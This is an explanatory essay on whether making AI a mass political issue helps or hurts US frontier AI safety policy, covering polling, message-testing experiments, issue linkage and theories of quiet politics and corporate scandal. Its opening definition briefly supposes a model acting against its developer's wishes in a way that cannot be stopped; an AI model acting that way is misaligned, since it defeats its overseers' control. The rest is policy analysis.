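# Whether public salience helps or hurts frontier AI safety policy

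## What is in dispute: public salience and frontier AI safety policy

Frontier AI safety policy is the set of rules, in force or proposed, for preventing severe harm from the most capable AI models. A model could cause such harm by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or by acting against its developer's wishes in a way the developer cannot stop. People who want binding rules disagree about how to get them. Some want to make AI a mass political issue, so that voters put pressure on politicians (the public route). Others want officials, experts and companies to negotiate the rules with little public attention (the quiet route). The dispute is sharpest in the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters.

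For most of the field's history, AI safety advocates relied almost entirely on quiet persuasion. They took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and argued for caution from there. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) cites a report by the research group Social Change Lab, which found that most advocacy was expert-driven, slow and cut off from the wider public. By then, a few groups had turned to protests and hunger strikes. In late March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction, partly on safety grounds.

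Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about the politics of AI, attacked the bill within days in *Press Play To Continue* (2026). A month later he criticized the strategy behind it in *Seductive Salience* (2026), which introduced much of the vocabulary used in the dispute.

### The rules at stake

"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment, so the set changes every few months. Laws need a firmer test. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, counts a model as frontier if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Any such threshold is a proxy for capability, and can become less accurate as training methods improve.

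The main kinds of rule, from mildest to strongest:

- Disclosure: a developer publishes how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds one. Protection for whistleblowers often goes with this.
- Incident reporting: a developer tells the government when something goes seriously wrong.
- Outside audits: an independent organisation checks the developer's tests and promises.
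- Licensing: a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases a model.
- A data-centre moratorium: nobody may build the large computing facilities on which frontier development depends. This slows AI indirectly.
- A pause: developers stop making more capable models, in one country or in several by agreement.

The route people favour depends a lot on where they stand on this ladder. Leicht would start with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then create a supervised market for outside assessors, and then add "surgical" measures for the problems they uncover. Pause advocates find this inadequate because an audit may show that a model is too dangerous to exist, and somebody must then have the power to stop it. A disclosure rule might pass without much public interest because companies can tolerate it, but it is hard to imagine a halt that would wipe out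 a large part of the industry's investment passing without a great deal of public interest.

### How a bill fails, and what pre-emption is

A federal bill has to pass the House and the Senate in the same form and then get past the president. Most bills fail in committee, often because the chair never schedules a vote, so no member has to go on record against them. If a bill leaves committee, the majority's leaders may still never bring it to the floor, and in the Senate 41 of the 100 members can usually block it, because ending debate takes 60 votes. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each chamber. Unfinished bills lapse when the two-year Congress ends. State legislatures work in broadly the same way, with a governor in place of the president, though few have anything like the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

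All this favours whoever wants nothing to happen. Supporters must win at every stage, and opponents need to win only once.

Pre-emption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can replace the state rules with a national standard or remove them without a replacement. The proposed state-law moratorium would have done the latter by banning states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Unusually, safety advocates were the side that needed to win only once.

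### Salience and the things people confuse with it

Salience is the weight people give an issue relative to others. It differs from support, which is the share of people who favour a policy when asked.

Suppose a bill would require frontier developers to admit outside auditors. In a poll of 1,000 voters, 800 support it. Asked what will decide their vote in November, the same 1,000 people name prices, health care and immigration, and none mentions AI. The bill has 80% support but practically no salience. A committee chair who lets it lapse loses none of those 800 votes and earns the gratitude of the companies that would have had to pay for the audits. A poll showing large majorities for AI regulation is therefore weak evidence that a politician will suffer politically for ignoring those majorities.

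If criminals used an AI model to help shut down a hospital, and newspapers wrote about little else for two weeks, media coverage of AI would rise. The salience of AI might rise too, or voters might read every article and still vote based on prices.

Suppose next that two Senate candidates take opposite sides on the audit bill and start to fight over it. This is politicisation, which means that politicians are contesting an issue, and it can happen before voters care at all. Leicht observes that politicians often make issues salient by choosing which ones to raise. His strategy depends on this, because politicians can still be talked out of raising an issue that none of them has picked up yet.

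Partisan polarisation means that the two parties' voters or politicians move to opposite positions. Suppose the electorate is split evenly between the parties, and the bill starts with 80% support in each but has 95% in one and 35% in the other after the Senate fight. Overall support is 65%, still a comfortable majority, but roughly half the Senate now has a reason to vote no. An issue can become highly salient without polarising if both parties' voters come to care about it and want the same thing.

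Salience is relative, so AI can rise among voters' concerns merely because inflation has eased. Voters may also care about only some aspects of AI. A voter who is furious about a data centre at the edge of town can make AI more salient without thinking about biological weapons. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) reports that AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue among American voters in 2026, and predicts that most people who take up the subject will care mainly about how it relates to beliefs they already hold.

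Leicht doubts that frontier safety will share fully in this rise. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), he said that catastrophic risks produce few smaller accidents that could alarm people gradually, and that most events frightening enough to change politics would themselves be disasters. Some campaigners think they can get around this problem through issue linkage, which means attaching safety to an existing grievance, such as jobs or child safety. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, says that people who worry first about everyday economic troubles can also believe in the more extreme dangers.

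### Riding the dragon

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once an aspect of AI becomes highly salient, policy on it starts to follow the general mood about prices, jobs and the state of the country, and the merits of the measure matter less. He is disputing a theory that he thinks most AI advocates hold, that public attention makes politicians interested in AI and they then act on what the public thinks about it.

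He sorts policy work into two categories. One is riding the dragon, which means to "accept an issue will be high-salience, and try to navigate it". This suits issues that will become salient whatever anyone does, and issues on which nothing can pass without public pressure. His main example is job losses from AI, which fit both descriptions. He thinks they will get public attention anyway, and that Congress would never agree to large-scale redistribution in private. Advocates who take this approach gain political force but give up control over the details.

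The other category is work that tries to avoid salience. It suits areas where policy has to be exact, because a second-best version would do harm rather than slightly less good. Leicht writes that frontier safety "might be one such area" and says the same of international treaties. He worries that heavy-handed rules would lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, beyond democratic control.

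Someone can "ride the dragon", meaning make use of public attention to AI, without having stirred it up. Leicht recommends this approach on jobs.

Leicht admits that the two categories overlap. Some issues need exact rules but either can't be settled without public attention or will attract it eventually. On these, he thinks advocates should form alliances, circulate the best available version of a policy, and use the prospect of a populist backlash to get companies to negotiate, but do nothing to speed up the attention. He also grants that a safety advocate who thinks the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is the best on offer might put frontier safety in the first category. Much therefore depends on how an issue is categorized, and anyone who believes that a crude halt is better than no law, or that companies will block every carefully drafted one, has little reason to accept Leicht's placement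 of frontier safety.

### Raising, steering and delaying

Slogans about "going public" or "staying quiet" run together three acts that have different costs and call for different skills.

Raising salience means making people care more than they otherwise would, through protests, advertising or a famous senator's speeches. There are at least two accounts of how this is supposed to work. In the familiar one, politicians act because they fear losing votes. The other comes from a reader who had recently met with congressional offices and commented under David Krueger's *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* (2026). The reader wrote that many politicians would already rather not run the risks of AI but are afraid to speak out alone. In this account, public awareness helps to educate politicians and signals that they are allowed to act, until each knows that the others want to act too. This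 requires visible public support, but the public need not be very angry.

Steering means shaping what politicians do with public attention that already exists or is coming. Most of this work is done early and takes few resources. For example, Leicht says that if populist politicians are going to demand a tax on AI "tokens" (the small units of text that models process), an advocate can explain to them now that a higher corporate income tax would be better policy and just as popular with voters. He suggests that industry can also steer, by preparing a position on jobs that friendly politicians could repeat without embarrassment, such as admitting that AI will displace some workers and offering generous but temporary welfare.

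Delaying means keeping an issue out of political debate for a time. Leicht thinks AI companies and their better-funded critics could do this together by persuading candidates, largely through political spending, to talk about the second-biggest issue instead. He wants to give officials until at least the lead-up to the next presidential election to finish a body of work, which the public would then judge.

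One organisation can combine these acts, for example by steering on jobs and delaying on treaties. People with opposite aims can also perform the same act. A company may want an issue kept quiet to prevent any law from passing, while Leicht wants it kept quiet to help a good law pass. Awareness among policymakers is also distinct from public salience. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the safety measures he favours need policymakers to be aware of the issue, and he saw that awareness growing as senior officials became alarmed by AI's usefulness for cyberattacks.

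Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes a related set of three options in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Advocates can try to increase political interest, among decision-makers or the wider public. They can prepare blueprints to steer that interest when it rises. Or they can work with the current level of interest, without trying to change salience, by looking for measures that also serve other goals, such as readiness for attacks on infrastructure. Whittlestone recommends that the field pursue all three at once, with different organisations working on different options. Leicht would object that the options interfere with each other, since a campaign that raises salience ends the low public attention that negotiators need.

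### Who stands where

Leicht favours steering public attention on jobs and delaying it on frontier safety. He has ties to the people he criticises, as his work has received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety.

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, wants to raise the issue's salience without making it partisan. Felix De Simone, an organiser at its American branch, told Transformer that a pause is already popular and that the group's job is to turn that support into action. In the terms set out above, he thinks a pause has support but lacks salience. He also said that the movement must avoid a partisan divide like the one over climate change "at all costs".

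ControlAI, a London campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), both raises salience and lobbies directly. It urges the public to write to legislators and briefs legislators in person.

Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risk, firmly supports raising public salience. He expects only a narrow window between a public too unconcerned to demand anything substantial and one so alarmed that getting rid of advanced AI chips seems moderate. He thinks "Stop AI" is simple enough for people to understand and trust, whereas more complex schemes depend on details that governments may get wrong. Other critics of Leicht put more weight on steering the movement against AI. They argue that it is forming with or without safety advocates, so the advocates should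 join it and influence what it asks for.

Industry is harder to place because companies do not all act together. Its most visible political effort is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). Transformer reported that the network started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who do not. Companies that want few rules generally do best when voters are not paying attention, so they probably prefer delay. But by the time of the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht thought many of the leading developers were becoming more open to some kind of coordinated slowdown.

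Leicht concedes that if companies seem set to fight every rule, it is rational for advocates of regulation to raise salience, including those who would have preferred to negotiate. His argument for keeping the issue quiet therefore depends on someone in the industry being willing to make a deal.

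## What voters are paying attention to

The public route depends on voters who care enough about AI to reward or punish politicians over it. In 2026 polls, the share of American voters paying attention to AI ranged from 1% to 56%, mostly because pollsters asked about it in different ways.

### Four ways of asking

Interviewers for Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list of answers. People name whatever is on their mind, usually something in the news or in their own finances. Few issues score high. When Pew Research Center asked voters an open question before the November 2026 midterms, government ethics ranked second, after the economy, with just 9%, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. An issue that worries a fifth of the country can easily score 1% if hardly anyone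 worries about it most.

Forced-choice questions give respondents a list of issues but still let them pick only one. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), which offered 16 options, only 1% of respondents picked AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% picked it as the second biggest, while 29% put the cost of living first. In May, Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts what Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI.

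These figures are less bad for AI than they look, because other issues also scored low. In the Navigator survey, 1% chose housing and 2% chose the conflict with Iran, which had been going on since February. In October, about 7 in 10 registered voters told the polling centre AP-NORC that ending the war should be one of Congress's highest priorities (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026). Five more months of war and a different sample explain some of the difference, but AP-NORC also used a priority list, in which people judge each issue separately and can call as many urgent as they like.

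A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken in the last days before the election asked voters both to name their top issue and to rate the importance of individual issues. According to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 48% of registered voters said the cost of living was the top issue in deciding their vote, 26% said democratic norms and 13% said immigration, which leaves 13% for all other issues. Yet 42% of the same voters said that limiting the construction of data centres was very important or the most important issue. So at least 29% of voters rated it that highly but were voting mainly on something else.

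Emerson College's September poll came closest to measuring how important AI policy itself is to voters. According to UA.News, AI regulation ranked just behind immigration and petrol prices among the issues voters considered important.

The polling firm SSRS ran the main 2026 exit poll for a group of news organisations (Asianet Newsable, *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes*, 2026). The national results in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) come from about 79,500 respondents, though some questions went to only half of them. SSRS asked voters how much various issues had influenced their votes. In CNN's figures, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or major (33%) factor. Nearly 90% said the same of the cost of living, and CBS News (2026) reported a similar share for corruption.

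CBS and NBC also reported that more than half of voters gave AI or data centres a lot of weight. They were probably reporting the same SSRS interviews, so the three reports are best treated as one finding.

A question about "factors" also asks voters to explain a choice after making it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of those voting said they saw their ballot as a vote against President Trump. Someone who had decided on that a year earlier could honestly tell an interviewer that data centres were a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) makes the stronger claim that opposition to data centres benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents voted for them. But large majorities of all voters opposed data centres and Democrats won more than half the vote, so most opponents would probably have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed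 nobody's mind.

Single-choice questions are the better guide to whether politicians could lose their seats by ignoring AI. Ratings are more useful for guessing whether voters would notice and approve if politicians acted on it. Politicians act on what they believe about voters, and those beliefs seem to have changed. In the spring of 2026, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. That was a good guess, given that 4% of Puck's respondents put AI in their top two. A month after the election, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. They based this on NBC's exit-poll figure, which comes from a question on which an issue can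 score highly far more easily.

### AI or data centres

The exit poll also cannot show how many voters care about the safety of AI models. CBS News describes the factor as "AI data centers", and Lau and colleagues describe NBC's version as "AI and data centers". Under either wording, a voter who fears that an AI system will escape human control might answer "major factor", but so might one whose son cannot find a job as a programmer, or one whose electricity bill has gone up and who has no view on frontier models.

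Most voters clearly oppose data centres. In CNN's exit-poll results, 76% of voters opposed having one built in their community, and CBS found majorities against in urban, suburban and rural areas of the states it examined. Most Republicans were opposed too. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), opposition rose from 42% of voters in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites a similar rise, from 49% in an Annenberg poll early in the year to 61% that summer.

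People's objections to data centres are mostly about the buildings themselves. The local critics in the PBS report complained of noise, falling property values, water use and higher energy bills. CBS polling from earlier in 2026 found that scepticism came from perceived effects on the environment and resources, although more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the year.

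Opposition to data centres is probably about more than local nuisance. In the CBS exit poll, the majority of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and they opposed a local data centre. Those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Emerson found that opposition had risen by 27 percentage points among people with postgraduate degrees and by only 9 among those with a high school degree. It seems unlikely that new data centres near people's homes explain that gap. The cause could be a general dislike of AI or of the companies that build it, or just more exposure to news stories about data centres' water use, none of which is the same as wanting outside audits of frontier models.

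Opposition to data centres is therefore a poor measure of concern about frontier safety. It shows that many voters would accept some restraint on the AI industry, but it is little evidence of what else they would want restrained.

### Which worries move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several polls that asked directly about losing control of AI. About 60% of people said they were concerned, a share that had held steady, but few searched for the topic on Google. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk signed by prominent scientists and executives, but stayed very low overall. The first international AI safety summit that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam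 Raine, a 16-year-old who had been confiding in a chatbot. The contrast is large, though the paper acknowledges that search data is volatile and a poor guide to who will still care in six months.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages might get people to act. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity). Each respondent saw four randomly selected messages at a time and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They repeated this 15 times, seeing each message about three times. With this method, called maximum difference scaling, respondents can't call everything very important, as they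 can with a priority list.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so exact wording seems to have mattered least for that topic. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health were weaker, though one message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. Without it, that average would be about zero, meaning people picked the remaining messages as best and worst about equally often.

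According to the paper's abstract, existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. But in the detailed results, it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

It is hard to tell how much these differences matter politically, because the scores only compare the messages with one another. One of the six themes had to come last even if all of them moved people, and a high score doesn't show how many people would sign a petition. The survey had no control group that saw no message, no follow-up on what respondents did, and no measure of whether they gave AI more weight relative to issues such as inflation. Each theme had only three messages, so a few clumsy sentences could make a whole theme score poorly, as nearly happened with mental health. The test also took place a year before the midterms.

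Jobs scored highest of the themes on "would make me act", but people may mostly act by retraining rather than through politics. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Frontier safety policy also spans more than one theme in the ranking, because it covers weapons as well as extinction. A campaign for testing whether AI models can help build a biological weapon could talk about weapons, which ranked in the middle, without mentioning extinction, which ranked last.

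Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with anything they cannot relate to their own experience. They acknowledge that these ideas come from other fields and that they have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI. Nuclear war was also an extinction threat, but it did mobilise people. They explain this by noting that when the television film *The Day After* frightened Americans in 1983, everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many could remember the Second World War. If that is right, the public might not pay attention to AI catastrophe until something close to one happens, which is the problem Leicht raised.

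### Whether one worry crowds out another

Campaigners who focus on the present harms of AI, such as discrimination and disinformation, have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with survey experiments on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its present harms, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe did.

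Extinction can be the least persuasive of the six themes in the message test, and reading about it can still increase people's concern about extinction.

Safety advocates have the opposite fear, that jobs, chatbots and data centres will push catastrophic risk off the agenda. Hoes and Gilardi's result offers them only limited reassurance. In the experiments, a remote worry did not displace a nearer and stronger one, but displacement might well be easier in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern just after people had read some headlines, and a person can report being worried about ten things in a survey. Advocates expect to lose out on space in bills and time on committee calendars, which are much scarcer than concern.

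### The argument for issue linkage

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for linking frontier safety to more immediate worries, such as jobs and children. This argument holds only if several assumptions are all true.

One argument for joining forces with other constituencies is that safety advocates cannot win by themselves. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never have more power than the industry's money and influence without such allies. Leicht instead thinks the movement's best assets are the credibility of its experts and most people's vague support for regulating AI, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both. The small turnout shows only that safety cannot win as a mass movement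 on its own, which Leicht was not proposing to attempt.

Linkage also depends on many people having nearer worries, and many do. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In the United States, Emerson found that 63% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while 14% were more excited than concerned. In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer, voters felt worse about AI, on balance, than about the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Transformer gives the example of an imaginary family in Ohio: the father is uneasy about new AI rules at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, a teenager is using ChatGPT for unknown purposes, and an older child talks about leaving college for a job in construction. In the same article,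 John Sherman of the AI Risk Network said that safety advocates should actively seek out people with worries like these.

Everything then turns on whether anger about one of these things transfers to another. It could do so in at least three ways.

Concern might spread from one issue to another within a person's own mind. The mother of that teenager might start out worried about a chatbot, conclude that AI companies release products they do not understand, and then worry about what their more powerful products could do. McCoy thinks something like this is natural because complaints about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres share a cause, which he believes is a set of billionaires and executives whom nobody can hold to account. The CBS finding that views of AI and of data centres go together fits this account, but it fits equally well if people already disliked AI and then learned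 about data centres.

Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI and has spent a year and a half correcting mistaken claims about data centres, thinks the backlash is mostly about the data centres themselves. The evidence is a poll by the news site Heatmap that asked opponents an open-ended question about their reasons. Very few gave an answer resembling a concern about AI safety. Masley adds that people who object on environmental grounds often also believe that AI is useless. It's hard to believe both that chatbots are a waste of electricity and that their successors could overpower humanity. People who think AI is useless would have to change their minds before their anger could help the safety movement, and the anger gives them a reason not to.

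This is a good argument against relying on data centres, but it is weaker against the other worries, because someone who fears losing their job to AI already thinks AI is capable.

Transfer could also happen through a bargain between groups, without anyone changing their mind. Parents' organisations might back audits of frontier models in return for help with a children's bill. Safety advocates' experts and money might be enough to secure such a deal, but the small turnout at their protests suggests they cannot offer many votes.

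The last possibility is that the transfer happens through law. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that measures to stop chatbots from driving teenagers to suicide could include safety testing before release, independent audits, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. Once regulators have those powers and the staff to use them, they could extend them to catastrophic risks. They compare this with the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged over time into "the environment", though they offer this as a way of thinking, not a prediction. This is the most plausible of the three possibilities and relies least on public opinion, since it could work even if no voter cared about extinction.

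None of the experiments described here settles the question. The message test did not measure whether people who responded to messages about children became more supportive of rules for frontier models. In a simple experiment, researchers could show half of a sample a story about a chatbot and a suicide, then ask everyone how they feel about outside audits of the most capable models and how much the issue would affect their vote.

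### What happens to safety in the coalition

Even if the anger does transfer, safety measures still have to survive the negotiations over a bill, and Leicht expects that they would not. He thinks a movement that takes up everyone's complaints would end up dropping the one about catastrophe, because it brings in the fewest people. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups who turn up will decide what is in the law, so safety advocates who stay away will get nothing. Both could be right, in which case advocates should join but keep their expectations low.

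Masley describes how data centres in particular might use up voters' attention to AI. If one candidate wants strict regulation of AI models to prevent catastrophe and another wants to ban data centres, Masley suspects that voters would see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who supports a ban would then get credit for acting on AI, and a second bill, on frontier models, may seem unnecessary. Masley is openly unsure about this and accepts that the public might get both policies. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also raises the question of how rising attention affects what a law contains.

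Restricting data centres, the popular measure, may also do little good. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centres in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, assuming developers built none of the blocked facilities elsewhere. Developers train frontier models at perhaps a dozen sites, often far from angry neighbours, and as far as Masley knows, no local campaign has blocked one of those. Most restrictions would make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, who would see less of what the newest models can do. Masley thinks a national data-centre moratorium might be reasonable policy if combined with strict controls on exports to China. Someone who thinks local fights are likely to lead to that combination has a much better case for joining them.

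Some of the anger about data centres rests on false claims, such as the claim that every question to a chatbot uses up a bottle of water. Masley argues that safety advocates already ask people to believe something very strange, and cannot risk being caught agreeing with statistics they know are wrong. Masley knows of no safety group that does this. Advocates can still link safety to other complaints about AI, as long as those complaints are true.

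Which public complaint advocates link to frontier safety probably matters more than whether they link one at all. Messages about jobs scored highest in the message test, but the natural remedies for job losses are welfare payments and retraining, which would not make a frontier model safer. Data centres produce the angriest meetings, but refusing a building permit does not provide a basis for requiring audits. Messages about children scored nearly as well as those about jobs, and the remedies overlap with what safety advocates want, but Trippenbach and colleagues warn that legislators may settle for an age limit on chatbots.

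## Whether public attention weakens industry influence

Campaigners think companies win when the public isn't paying attention, so they look for complaints that voters share. Political scientists have made a similar argument since the 1950s, and since 2020 a few have tested parts of it with experiments.

### Bringing in the audience

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought politics was mostly about which fights take place at all. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), he argued that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, but only a few become important. One way to stop a conflict from growing is to hold no vote on it and give no agency the power to act. People also differ in how well they can see what the government does. Bankers, druggists and importers watch it closely because it carries out its policies through them, while most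 people see it from a distance. Schattschneider thought a slight change in this visibility could change who wins.

His later book *The Semisovereign People* (1960) compared political conflict to a street fight with a crowd around it. The losing fighter has every reason to call on the crowd for help, while the winner wants it to stay out. In the same way, a group that keeps losing in committee rooms should try to get more people involved, and its opponents should try to prevent that. If only forty company lobbyists and four safety advocates are following a bill on outside audits, the advocates need to draw in more people.

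Schattschneider also argued that conflicts compete for the public's attention and loyalty, and that intense ones push out milder ones. The greatest danger to a cause is therefore a bigger, unrelated fight, not a direct attack by its opponents. An AI campaign in 2026 had to compete with the cost of living and a war.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, applied the idea to companies. Culpepper (2010) writes that business power "goes down as political salience goes up" in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of a book on corporate control in Europe and Japan. The book is mostly about the rules on who may buy a company and how. Managers care a great deal about these rules, but hardly anyone else does. Culpepper calls policymaking on such subjects quiet politics.

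Companies have several advantages when the public isn't paying attention, and the most useful is expertise. Governments often hand technical questions to committees of experts, and *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) points out that many of these experts are managers or company appointees. Officials usually don't mind because, as *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) explains, governments want a healthy economy and need somebody to tell them what business requires. The advantage should be especially large in frontier AI, where developers know far more about their unreleased models than any official does.

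Executives also belong to the same networks as senior politicians and civil servants, which makes private deals easier. And if the companies in an industry speak through one association, officials hear a single view of what is practical.

All of this depends on officials deferring to the companies. Once voters are angry, an official who accepts the companies' claims about what is feasible looks subservient to them, and access to ministers becomes something to hide. Companies can also stop working together. Culpepper cites research by Scott James on Britain after the financial crisis, which found that when it became clear the government would impose harsh structural reforms on the large banks, they stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own.

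A Swiss vote on executive pay is a clear example of public attention weakening business influence. The airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and people learned how much its managers had been paid despite the failure. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat" salaries in 2006. Business opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013, according to research that Morgan and Ibsen describe.

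Groups other than businesses can also use quiet politics. Danish trade unions have used it to make deals with employers, and some of those deals failed when members found out who would lose from them. Leicht's version of the quiet route assumes that safety experts could become insiders of this kind. Culpepper's theory allows for that, but it offers no reason to expect that they would have as much influence as the companies.

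In Culpepper's account, voters can also influence governments without paying attention, as long as governments think they are. A politician who wrongly believes that constituents are furious about AI will behave much like one whose constituents are.

### How a scandal is supposed to work

Quiet politics explains why companies usually win, but not how an obscure subject gains public attention. Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a Harvard scholar of public opinion, address this question in their book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026). They described its argument in a podcast interview, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026).

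The process begins with latent opinion, a term from the political scientist V. O. Key. Here it means underlying discontent that nobody has yet mobilized. Politicians already know about the views that ordinary polls record and have learned to manage them, but latent opinion worries politicians because they cannot tell how large it is or what might set it off.

A focusing event then draws attention to the subject. For Culpepper and Lee, this is typically a corporate scandal, in which a company breaks a law or a widely shared norm, somebody reveals it, and the media keep reporting on it. The scandal makes people angry, and it also makes a hard question easier. Few people have a view on how to regulate complex securities, but almost everyone has one on whether a bank may cheat its customers.

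A scandal creates common knowledge because everyone hears the same story. Suppose 10,000 people in a district privately distrust a bank. Each assumes that complaining is pointless because nobody else cares, so their senator hears nothing. After a televised hearing, each knows that the others are angry too, and so does the senator. A reader of Krueger's blog made a similar point, that members of Congress may be willing to act on AI but afraid to go first.

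Turning public anger into law still takes a policy entrepreneur, somebody inside or outside government who has a proposal ready and will keep pushing it. Culpepper says these people have tenacity in common, and that it helps to be "a little bit crazy".

Culpepper told Grossmann that AI is a classic case of latent opinion. Majorities on the left and right want more regulation, but politicians have ignored them for fear of losing out to China or damaging an economy that depends on AI investment. Culpepper expects a financial crash or a safety failure to set off public anger, followed by "big AI regulation".

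If this theory is right, it supports some parts of the public route more than others. Campaigners cannot choose when a scandal happens, but they can investigate companies, publicise what they find, and have a bill ready. A general campaign to make people care more about AI plays a smaller part, because according to the theory the discontent already exists. Of the three acts described earlier (raising, steering and delaying), the theory supports steering most.

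### What the experiments found

Lee told Grossmann that the book draws on surveys of nearly 70,000 people over almost a decade. The underlying papers test only whether reading about a scandal changes what people want.

The largest experiment is in Culpepper, Jung and Lee's *Banklash* (2024). They recruited 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States in early 2020, and about 17,500 of them came back for the main experiment. Each read one article, either about the ordinary business of a company that was not a bank (Office Depot in the United States) or about a real banking scandal (Wells Fargo in the United States). The scandal article had five versions. One gave only the facts, two added comments from a party of the left or of the right, one described how banks had captured their regulators, and one told a victim's story. Everyone then answered six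 questions about regulating banks, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 5.

All five versions raised support for regulation by between 0.10 and 0.13 points, or 13% to 17% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). This is a small shift, as one would expect from a single news article.

The victim's story raised support by 0.11 points and the plain account by 0.10, a difference well within the margin of error. This surprised Lee, who had worked as an organiser and had a strong hunch that victims would move people more. Campaigners often share that hunch, and the result gives them no reason to leave victims out, since the victim's story worked as well as the other versions. The experiment's story was about a bank mistreating a customer, and something like a teenager's suicide may affect readers differently.

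Stories about villains may be more useful than stories about victims for building support for regulation. *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, by Culpepper and Lee, reports a 2016 experiment with articles about the investment bank Goldman Sachs. People who read an article focused on its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, felt more negative, wanted more regulation and blamed banks more for the financial crisis than a control group did. As far as these papers show, no experiment has directly compared villain stories with victim stories.

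The *Banklash* results were less consistent across countries. In the main experiment, the effect was clear in four countries but not in Switzerland or Britain. The researchers repeated the experiment that autumn with different scandals and only the version about captured regulators, and the combined effect fell to 0.06 points. It was clear in Australia, France and Britain but absent in Switzerland, Germany and the United States. The American article in this round was about Goldman Sachs, the company at the centre of the theory's best-known case. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the American result to the heated climate before the 2020 presidential election. If they are right, scandals that break in an election year may help campaigners less.

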